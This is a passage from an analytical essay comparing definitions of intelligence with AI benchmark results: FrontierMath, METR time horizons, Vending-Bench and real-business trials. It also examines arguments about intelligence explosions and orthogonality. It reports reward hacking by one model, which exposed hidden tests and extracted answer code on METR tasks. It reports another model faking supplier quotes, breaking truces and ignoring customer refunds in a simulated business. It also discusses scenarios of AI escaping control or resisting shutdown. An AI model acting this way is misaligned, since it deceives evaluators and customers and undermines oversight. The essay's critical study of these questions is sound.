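| Maximising reward | Poor | Mixed | Weak for comparing people with machines | Excellent |
| Adapting to environments | Too broad | Can be high | Weak, because nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor | Doubtful | Satisfactory | Fairly poor |
| Predicting | Incomplete | Mixed | High | Excellent |
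| Predicting and benefiting | Best | Better than prediction alone | High | Slightly worse than prediction alone |

The last row is the definition Chen prefers, which adds the ability to benefit from accurate predictions. In one of his examples, two people expect rain but only one takes an umbrella. In another, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil while she waits for the price to fall, and the other reserves olive presses early and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen thinks the second person is more intelligent, although their predictions were equally good.

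Several of Chen's reasons don't hold up. He groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Pei Wang's under adaptation, and reports a survey in which 56 percent of the experts who responded agreed with Wang's. But only Legg and Hutter's definition requires success, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. Chen also says that Chollet's definition assumes unlimited data and prior knowledge, even though Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience. And he claims that rewarding success favours greedy agents, because they take the most they can at every step. But Legg and Hutter count total reward, so an agent that takes a small reward and loses a larger one scores lower.

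He also applies his criteria unevenly. He rates adaptation lower because nobody can test an agent in every environment, but nobody can test every prediction either. He would test his own definition in simulated worlds, which would work equally well for testing adaptation. He objects that reward means different things to people and machines, but relies on "benefit", which has the same problem.

The word "benefit" also conflicts with Chen's own example of the man in the robot, which he used to show that a stronger body shouldn't count as intelligence. The man benefits more from the same predictions when he has the robot, just as the person who reserved the olive presses needed money as well as foresight.

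His definition does have one advantage over Legg and Hutter's. It requires the benefit to come from a prediction, so it excludes lucky winners and tardigrades that survive without foreseeing anything. It also seems to exclude Block's table, but that is hard to check. Chen suggests testing a laundry robot by asking it when it expects to hang the clothes out and then measuring how wet they are at the end. A machine that looked up both its forecast and its actions in a table would pass, and a tester would have to look inside it to learn that it had predicted nothing.

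## How do today's AI systems score under each definition?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in one of the hardest mathematics tests written for AI. At the end of November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, started five small businesses and sold nothing in three days. The mathematics result suggests high intelligence if intelligence is skill at a task, but anyone who defines it as the ability to achieve goals also has to explain the lack of sales.

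### Research mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the mathematics test, FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains a few dozen research-level problems. Epoch keeps the problems private, so nobody can look up the answers, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may run code and search the web for mathematical papers. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the problems in Epoch's run, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6 percent for the new model.

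OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which raises the question of whether it trained its models on the problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it didn't have, whereas training on the 28 should have made it do better on them. The groups are too small to prove much, but the results show no sign of cheating. Astra's score of 98 percent leaves room for only about one failure, so if Epoch still held back a similar share, Astra must have solved nearly all the hidden problems too.

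As with Deep Blue's chess, the score doesn't tell us what else Astra can do.

### Ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues measured breadth instead in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and his colleagues took ten broad abilities, adapted human tests of each for machines, and gave each a tenth of the total score.

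| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These totals are out of date, since several generations of models have followed GPT-5. Astra would presumably do better, at least at on-the-spot reasoning, given its results on the ARC games.

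GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics because the standard is a well-educated adult, although even the stronger GPT-5 Pro solved only 13 percent of FrontierMath's Tier 4. The jump from 13 to 98 percent would therefore add nothing to a model's AGI score. Someone who measures task skill would still call it enormous progress, but to judge breadth, one would ask whether the newer model can remember what it learned a week earlier.

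GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. If we instead multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, another standard way to average, GPT-5's overall score drops from 57 percent to zero. Zero seems too low for a model that reads, writes and calculates well. But 57 percent is too high if other abilities depend on memory, because someone who forgot every day's work would be hard to employ, however well they could write.

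A system's score also depends on which abilities are counted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory ones from the psychologists' scheme. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement and half to the average of several kinds of reasoning. A perfect reasoner with no body would score 0.5, as would a cat with full marks for sensing and movement and none for reasoning.

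One advantage of using an existing theory is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can narrow it to the ones a favoured model is good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes this advantage, but also finds that the score doesn't require a model to cope with unfamiliar conditions or act on its own. A model could get 100 percent by answering questions well without ever finishing a project.

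### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measure of how well models finish projects is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

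METR starts by timing people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80 percent reliability could therefore trust this model only with jobs of up to an hour.

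Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper end of a model's range, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had.

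Tenfold increases in an AI's time horizon also aren't all equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

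Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unlike real work. A program can score them automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage messy ones, though success at tidy tasks doesn't show that it can.

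METR has since tried some messier tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

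Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google also show much shorter horizons on real work. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Employees choose which jobs to give a model, so these data don't measure quite the same thing as METR's fixed tasks, but they are closer to what an employer wants to know.

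### Does cheating count as winning?

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol's early submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to check the final answer. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

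| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Dropping the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

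If intelligence means winning, the definition has to specify whether getting a high score by an unintended route counts as a win. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it does if the reward is the test score, because a stolen answer gets the same reward as one the system worked out itself. Under Yudkowsky's measure, Sol won if it preferred a high score and lost if it preferred a working program, but we can't tell which it preferred from these runs alone.

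An employer should count these runs as failures, because Sol got a high score without writing the program that the score was supposed to represent, and a company with a real bug has no hidden answer for the model to copy. Dolbear's eagle also broke the rules, but failing it seems unfair because it did reach the top of the tree.

Someone assessing the danger should count the cheating runs differently, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system takes skill, and the model might use that skill elsewhere. Treating the runs as failures may also understate Sol's ability, because it might have been able to complete some of the tasks without cheating. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the rules were unclear, the tester is partly to blame.

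### A simulated business

METR's tasks have a definite end. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a more open-ended test called Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that the best early models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Some misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when a model's memory filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

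The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harsher. It gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, keep the machine stocked and pay $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Under the instructions, only the model's bank balance at the end counts.

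On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol made $9,619. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average, though most people would probably earn less than that.

Andon Labs also has a competitive version, in which several models run machines at the same location. Sol beat Opus 5 in that version, although Opus 5 had earned more when each ran its machine alone. The ranking of two models on the same kind of goal can therefore change when rivals are present.

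Opus 5 lost despite using tactics that most people would call dishonest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes to get better prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, while Sol broke two. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, compared with Sol's $655, and in one run reasoned that ignoring refund emails had no clear penalty. TechFeed adds that Opus 5 started selling wholesale without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

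These tactics are harder to dismiss than Sol's cheating on METR's tasks, because the instructions made money the only goal. A model that gains money by ignoring a refund request has done well by that goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the earlier Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, so a ranking by earnings would place it below them. Nobody would want to conclude that becoming more honest had made it less intelligent. A fairer test would include customers' trust and legal penalties in the environment, or state honesty as part of the goal.

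### Real customers

In November 2026, Andon Labs replaced the simulation with real money. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account and no human help. The models had to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and avoid cold outreach, and they couldn't sell anything a customer could get from a chatbot.

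All 15 businesses lost money. The averages below come from the sales and losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. A model that did nothing would presumably have ranked above all three. Fable 5.2 came second, but someone hiring a manager might reasonably prefer it because it was the only one to find more than one customer, with ideas such as Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs.

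The test is also weak evidence of how the models compare with people. Most human founders would be losing money after 77 hours too, and some good businesses take years to make a profit. A longer test with human competitors under the same rules would be much better evidence.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that even people don't have general intelligence. On a podcast in December 2025, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people only seem general to themselves. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't search through enough moves. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer.

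Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argues that the human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. People play chess imperfectly, but he finds it more remarkable that they invented it with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

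Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun is right that people would do badly on an average over all possible problems, but that is a strange standard, because nobody faces most of those problems. Hassabis's standard is the ability to compute anything in principle. An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory meets it, yet learns nothing until somebody gives it a program that learns. Meeting that standard therefore doesn't show how much a brain can learn in a lifetime.

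LeCun and three co-authors later proposed a different target in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They want AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. This puts learning ahead of breadth for its own sake. The tester still has to decide which tasks are important, and so faces the same choice of weights as before.

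### Are current systems generally intelligent?

If general intelligence means being able to make a decent attempt at most mental tasks, the best current models have a good claim to it. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, a single model can do research mathematics, write software, learn unfamiliar games and run a simulated shop. On the ten-ability scale, GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult at reading, writing and mathematics. Its successors' failures don't obviously count against them, because most people can't solve research problems or start a profitable business in three days either.

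The case against is that the models have been weak at things almost every adult can do. People remember what they learned last month and get better at a job by doing it, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically, as in much paid work. Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis in January as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. LeCun, who disagreed with him about human intelligence, agreed that language models would not lead there. Both spoke eight months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so their verdicts don't account for its results.

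Hendrycks and his colleagues' definition counts against GPT-5, because it requires a system to match an educated adult in every ability. Judging Astra by this definition would require new scores. One useful test would give Astra and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months, with the same tools for keeping notes. If the employee kept improving but Astra was still making the same mistakes in the last week as in the first, Astra would lack an ability that almost every working adult has, however well it scored in mathematics.

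## What goes wrong when an argument switches between definitions?

People who predict that AI will become very powerful often start from its test scores. A common version of the argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. AI is becoming more intelligent, as its rising test scores show.
3. So AI will become able to achieve almost any goal, including improving itself and gaining power.

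The steps seem to follow because the word "intelligent" connects them, but its meaning changes. In step 2 it means doing well on cognitive tests, such as mathematics problems and puzzles, and in step 3 it means success in general. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. The argument "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark" contains the same mistake, because "light" refers first to weight and then to colour.

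*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, suggests taking the word "intelligence" out of a claim about AI and seeing whether anything is missing. Without the word, the argument is that AI's test scores are rising, so AI will become able to achieve almost any goal. It then clearly needs another premise, that systems with higher test scores are also better at achieving other kinds of goals.

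That premise may well be true, but it needs evidence. We can't establish it from GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect mathematics score or refute it from the three days its successor went without a sale.

Step 3 also claims more than the premise would support. A pupil whose marks rise every year is getting better at physics, but it doesn't follow that she will one day solve every physics problem. Gaining power depends on an agent's position as well as its ability, as Patel and Vinding argue.

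### True by definition

One way to avoid the switch is to mean success in every step. Muehlhauser and Salamon did this partly to avoid objections to human-centred ideas of intelligence. Step 3 is then much easier to reach, but test scores no longer establish step 2. The missing premise has only moved:

| What "intelligence" means | Do higher test scores show more of it? | Does more of it bring more success? |
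|---|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tests | Yes | Only if evidence links the two |
| Success at goals in general | Only if evidence links the two | Yes, by definition |

*AGI Safety from First Principles*, a 2020 report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, which he meant as a simpler version of Legg and Hutter's definition. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a related objection to the report, complaining that Legg and Hutter's definition makes intelligence good for an agent in principle. The reader expected more intelligent agents to do better, but wanted a definition that left researchers to find out whether they do.

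For example, suppose a novice puts her savings in an index fund and gains £10. An amateur studies company accounts, picks his own shares and loses £10. A professional studies the accounts more carefully and gains £20. If every environment were like this, the amateur would be the least intelligent of the three by Legg and Hutter's definition, even though he reasoned more than the novice.

Ngo accepted this result. If more of a usually valuable trait made an agent do worse across all environments, he would say it made the agent less intelligent. He thought this could happen only if someone had chosen a very odd set of environments or the change had left the agent thinking badly.

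The reader then gave a more realistic case. People may prefer to make deals with an agent that can prove it isn't clever enough to cheat them. If less clever agents did better for this reason, the definition would count them as cleverer, which seems wrong. Ngo liked the example and agreed that a definition based on processes such as planning and abstraction would be useful.

The claim that more intelligent agents achieve more can be a discovery only if we measure intelligence separately from achievement. The Swedish army tested men years before any of them became chief executives, so the link between their test results and their later careers is a discovery. If the army had waited and called the successful men intelligent, it would have learned nothing about what made them successful.

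### A theory of being better at everything

Robin Hanson made fun of the broad definition in "The Betterness Explosion", a blog post that Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, dates to June 2011. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to improve himself. Now better, he improves the theory, and before long he can take over the world.

The story sounds silly because nobody expects one theory to explain how to make better jokes, better armies and better hair. Hanson thinks a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness. He accepts that such theories can exist but doubts they would add much power.

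A reader objected that the comparison is unfair because many kinds of intelligent behaviour may share a mechanism, whereas no single mechanism makes a cup of tea, a car and a planet better. Engineers who improved a shared mechanism would improve every kind of behaviour that depends on it.

This is a good reply if intelligence means cognitive ability. A person uses the same memory to learn chess, French and cooking, so a better memory would help with all three. But Hanson was objecting to a definition that covers success at everything, and success also depends on allies, money and factories, which share no such mechanism. Someone who gives this reply has therefore switched from the meaning in step 1 to the one in step 2, and still has to show how much a better mechanism would add to success.

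Hanson later made a different objection in his interview with Hanania. He called any corporation "a superintelligence of sorts", because it can do far more than any individual. Corporations also improve themselves, but slowly, and none has taken over the world. Hanania asked whether software might be easier to improve than a company like Walmart. Hanson answered that people already use code to improve code wherever it helps, and that this produces the growth we see. Anyone who predicts much faster growth has to explain where it would come from.

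Part of the explanation could be that a corporation can't redesign its employees' brains or make a thousand copies of its best engineer, while an AI system might be able to redesign and copy itself. This is a reason to expect an AI system to improve faster than a corporation, but we can't infer from it how much faster.

### Strength and steroids

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander defends talking about intelligence against the complaint that it treats a loose idea as a single thing. He argues that most useful concepts summarise things that tend to go together. People can say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother without believing in one substance called strength. They mean that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on.

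Such a summary has limits. If Tyson can punch harder but Arnold Schwarzenegger can lift more, there may be no answer to which is stronger. Similarly, Einstein was plainly more intelligent than a toddler, but we may not be able to rank him against Beethoven. And if arm strength, grip strength and winning fights turned out to be unrelated, Alexander would agree that we should stop talking about strength.

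He also uses strength to explain how an ability could be used to increase itself. Suppose someone locks steroids in a box with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. People have similarly used their intelligence to improve their thinking, by inventing writing and by adding iodine to the diets of people who lacked it. If machines become better than people at designing computer chips, they could help build more capable machines.

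Alexander claims only that this idea makes sense, not that it will happen. His defence also doesn't fill the gap between steps 2 and 3. The abilities he lists for Einstein are arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how to build things, and a system's score on one of them may be good evidence about the others. Gaining power isn't on the list, and although we could add it, as we could add "earns a lot of money" to the list for strength, we would first have to find out whether it correlates with the other abilities.

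### Chalmers's missing premise

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the missing premise without the word "intelligence". He begins with an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine cleverer than any person would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one cleverer than itself. That machine could design a still cleverer one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

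The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and accepts that it might fail. A gain of 10 percent in one generation of machines might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would then never get more than about 21 percent above the starting point. If the gain stayed at 10 percent, they would be more than 100 times as intelligent after 49 generations.

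These figures also depend on how we measure intelligence. If successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, their progress looks explosive. If we count the zeros instead, the scores are 1, 2 and 3, and progress looks steady. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another. He therefore requires the scale to fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence fairly well.

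Critics may still doubt that a single scale exists, so Chalmers replaces intelligence with two abilities. He calls them G, which helps a system to make better systems, and H, which is whatever ability we care about. G might be programming, and H might be some kind of reasoning. His argument then needs three premises:

- Systems with more G are better, by at least as large a proportion, at making systems with G.
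- People can make a system that has more G than they have.
- A large enough increase in G always brings a certain small increase in H.

If all three are true, G will grow explosively and H will grow with it, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort prevents this.

The argument depends on the third premise, which the word "intelligence" obscured and which could be false. If each tenfold increase in programming ability adds one point to a system's ability to win political allies, that ability will keep rising as programming ability grows. But if the first tenfold increase adds one point and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed two points.

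Chalmers doesn't assume that the premise holds for every H. He mentions doing science, taking over the world and being happy as abilities people might care about, and he finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, but Chalmers needs the link to hold only in some type of machine we can build.

The first premise needs checking too, because designing better AI takes more than programming. Models that were good at coding failed to design useful tests of AI for METR. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues more generally that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on assumptions about growth that have too little support, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't solve this problem. So Chalmers has repaired the argument's logic, but we still don't know whether its premises are true.

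### Clever machines with foolish goals

Some philosophers find a similar switch in an argument about what a very capable AI would do with its abilities. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Passing an exam is an instrumental goal for a student who wants to pass only because she wants to be a doctor.

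Bostrom says a machine's final goal could be to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to an end, which is as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to become stupid.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out how people use this thesis to argue that AI could end humanity:

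1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but think each is true in a different sense of "intelligence". In the first premise, "superintelligent" means far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, which should include thinking about which goals are worth having. They call this general intelligence. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal that is taken as given.

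If both premises use general intelligence, the second looks false. Someone who grew up believing that life is about counting sand could think it over and give up that belief, so a far better thinker should be able to do the same.

Using instrumental intelligence in both premises makes the first look doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, but it threatens nobody because it only evaluates moves in the game. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could think this broadly wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go matters.

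They don't conclude that AI is safe. They think a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage, and they admit they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### Would it question its goal?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He points out that thinking about bribes and power supplies helps the machine win at Go. Similarly, the general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war. So the goal of winning explains the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary, since the machine looks beyond the board only as far as it needs to in order to win.

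Häggström accepts that such a machine could also think about its final goal. But it would have to judge any other goal by the one it already has. If someone suggested that it protect ecosystems instead of making paperclips, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one.

The machine might change its goal under threat. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read the machine's code and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the machine obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

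People seem to be a counterexample, since they change their goals after thinking about them. When Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, several readers replied that the goals people change are mostly instrumental. A woman who wants chocolate but decides against it after reading how much fat it contains may have cared more about being thin all along.

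That is often true, but we can use it to explain away any case. If a monk gives up his faith after years of doubt, we can always say that faith was never his final goal. Häggström's argument has the same problem. He argues that a machine that dropped paperclips for something worthier would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and he concedes that this is a little circular. He assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

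Another reader offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a version of AIXI with limits on its computing, though it would still need far too much computing for anyone to build. It would be extremely good at achieving its goal and would never revise it. The paper's reply was that AIXI-tl keeps its goal only because it can't reason about goals at all. But this concedes the main point, that a wide view of the world doesn't have to come with the ability to question goals. AIXI-tl has the wide view, since it considers anything in its surroundings that might affect its reward.

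A machine might also work out that its goal is wrong and not care. One reader who believes in objective moral facts made this point, so the reply doesn't depend on thinking that morality is a matter of opinion. According to Häggström, three things must all be true before we can count on a superintelligent machine to become good:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
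- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gave the first a 50% chance of being true, and each later one a 50% chance if the earlier ones are true, would give all three together a one in eight chance.

Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom in which the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is probably not human brains. A machine might also recognize what matters too late. One LessWrong reader imagined a machine that is too busy with Go to think about ethics. It destroys all life and spends 30 million years proving theorems about the game before noticing that Go didn't matter.

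### What survives

Müller and Cannon are right that a program confined to a Go board is no threat to humanity, but instrumental intelligence doesn't have to be narrow. An agent can score very highly on Legg and Hutter's broad measure without questioning a goal, because the tester sets the goals. Both premises can use this sense of "intelligence", so the charge of equivocation fails.

The argument still has a weakness, because the second premise is only that a superintelligent machine could have a harmful goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by switching between this weak claim and a stronger one. The weak claim is a reason not to assume that a clever machine will be kind, but it doesn't show how likely a harmful goal is. To estimate that, we would need evidence about which goals developers'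 methods produce and whether those goals stay the same as a system becomes more capable. A system that revises its goals isn't necessarily safer, since it could replace a harmless goal with a harmful one.

The first premise can be weaker than Müller and Cannon made it. A LessWrong reader told them that most people who worry about AI think it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon agreed that the argument may not need the stronger claim.

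The more modest argument is that people may build a machine far better than they are at achieving goals, that they may lose control of it, and that its goals may be harmful. This shows there is a risk, though not how large it is, and it doesn't use the word "intelligence". Someone could reasonably refuse to call a machine intelligent if it never considers whether paperclips are worth making, but the machine would be just as dangerous.
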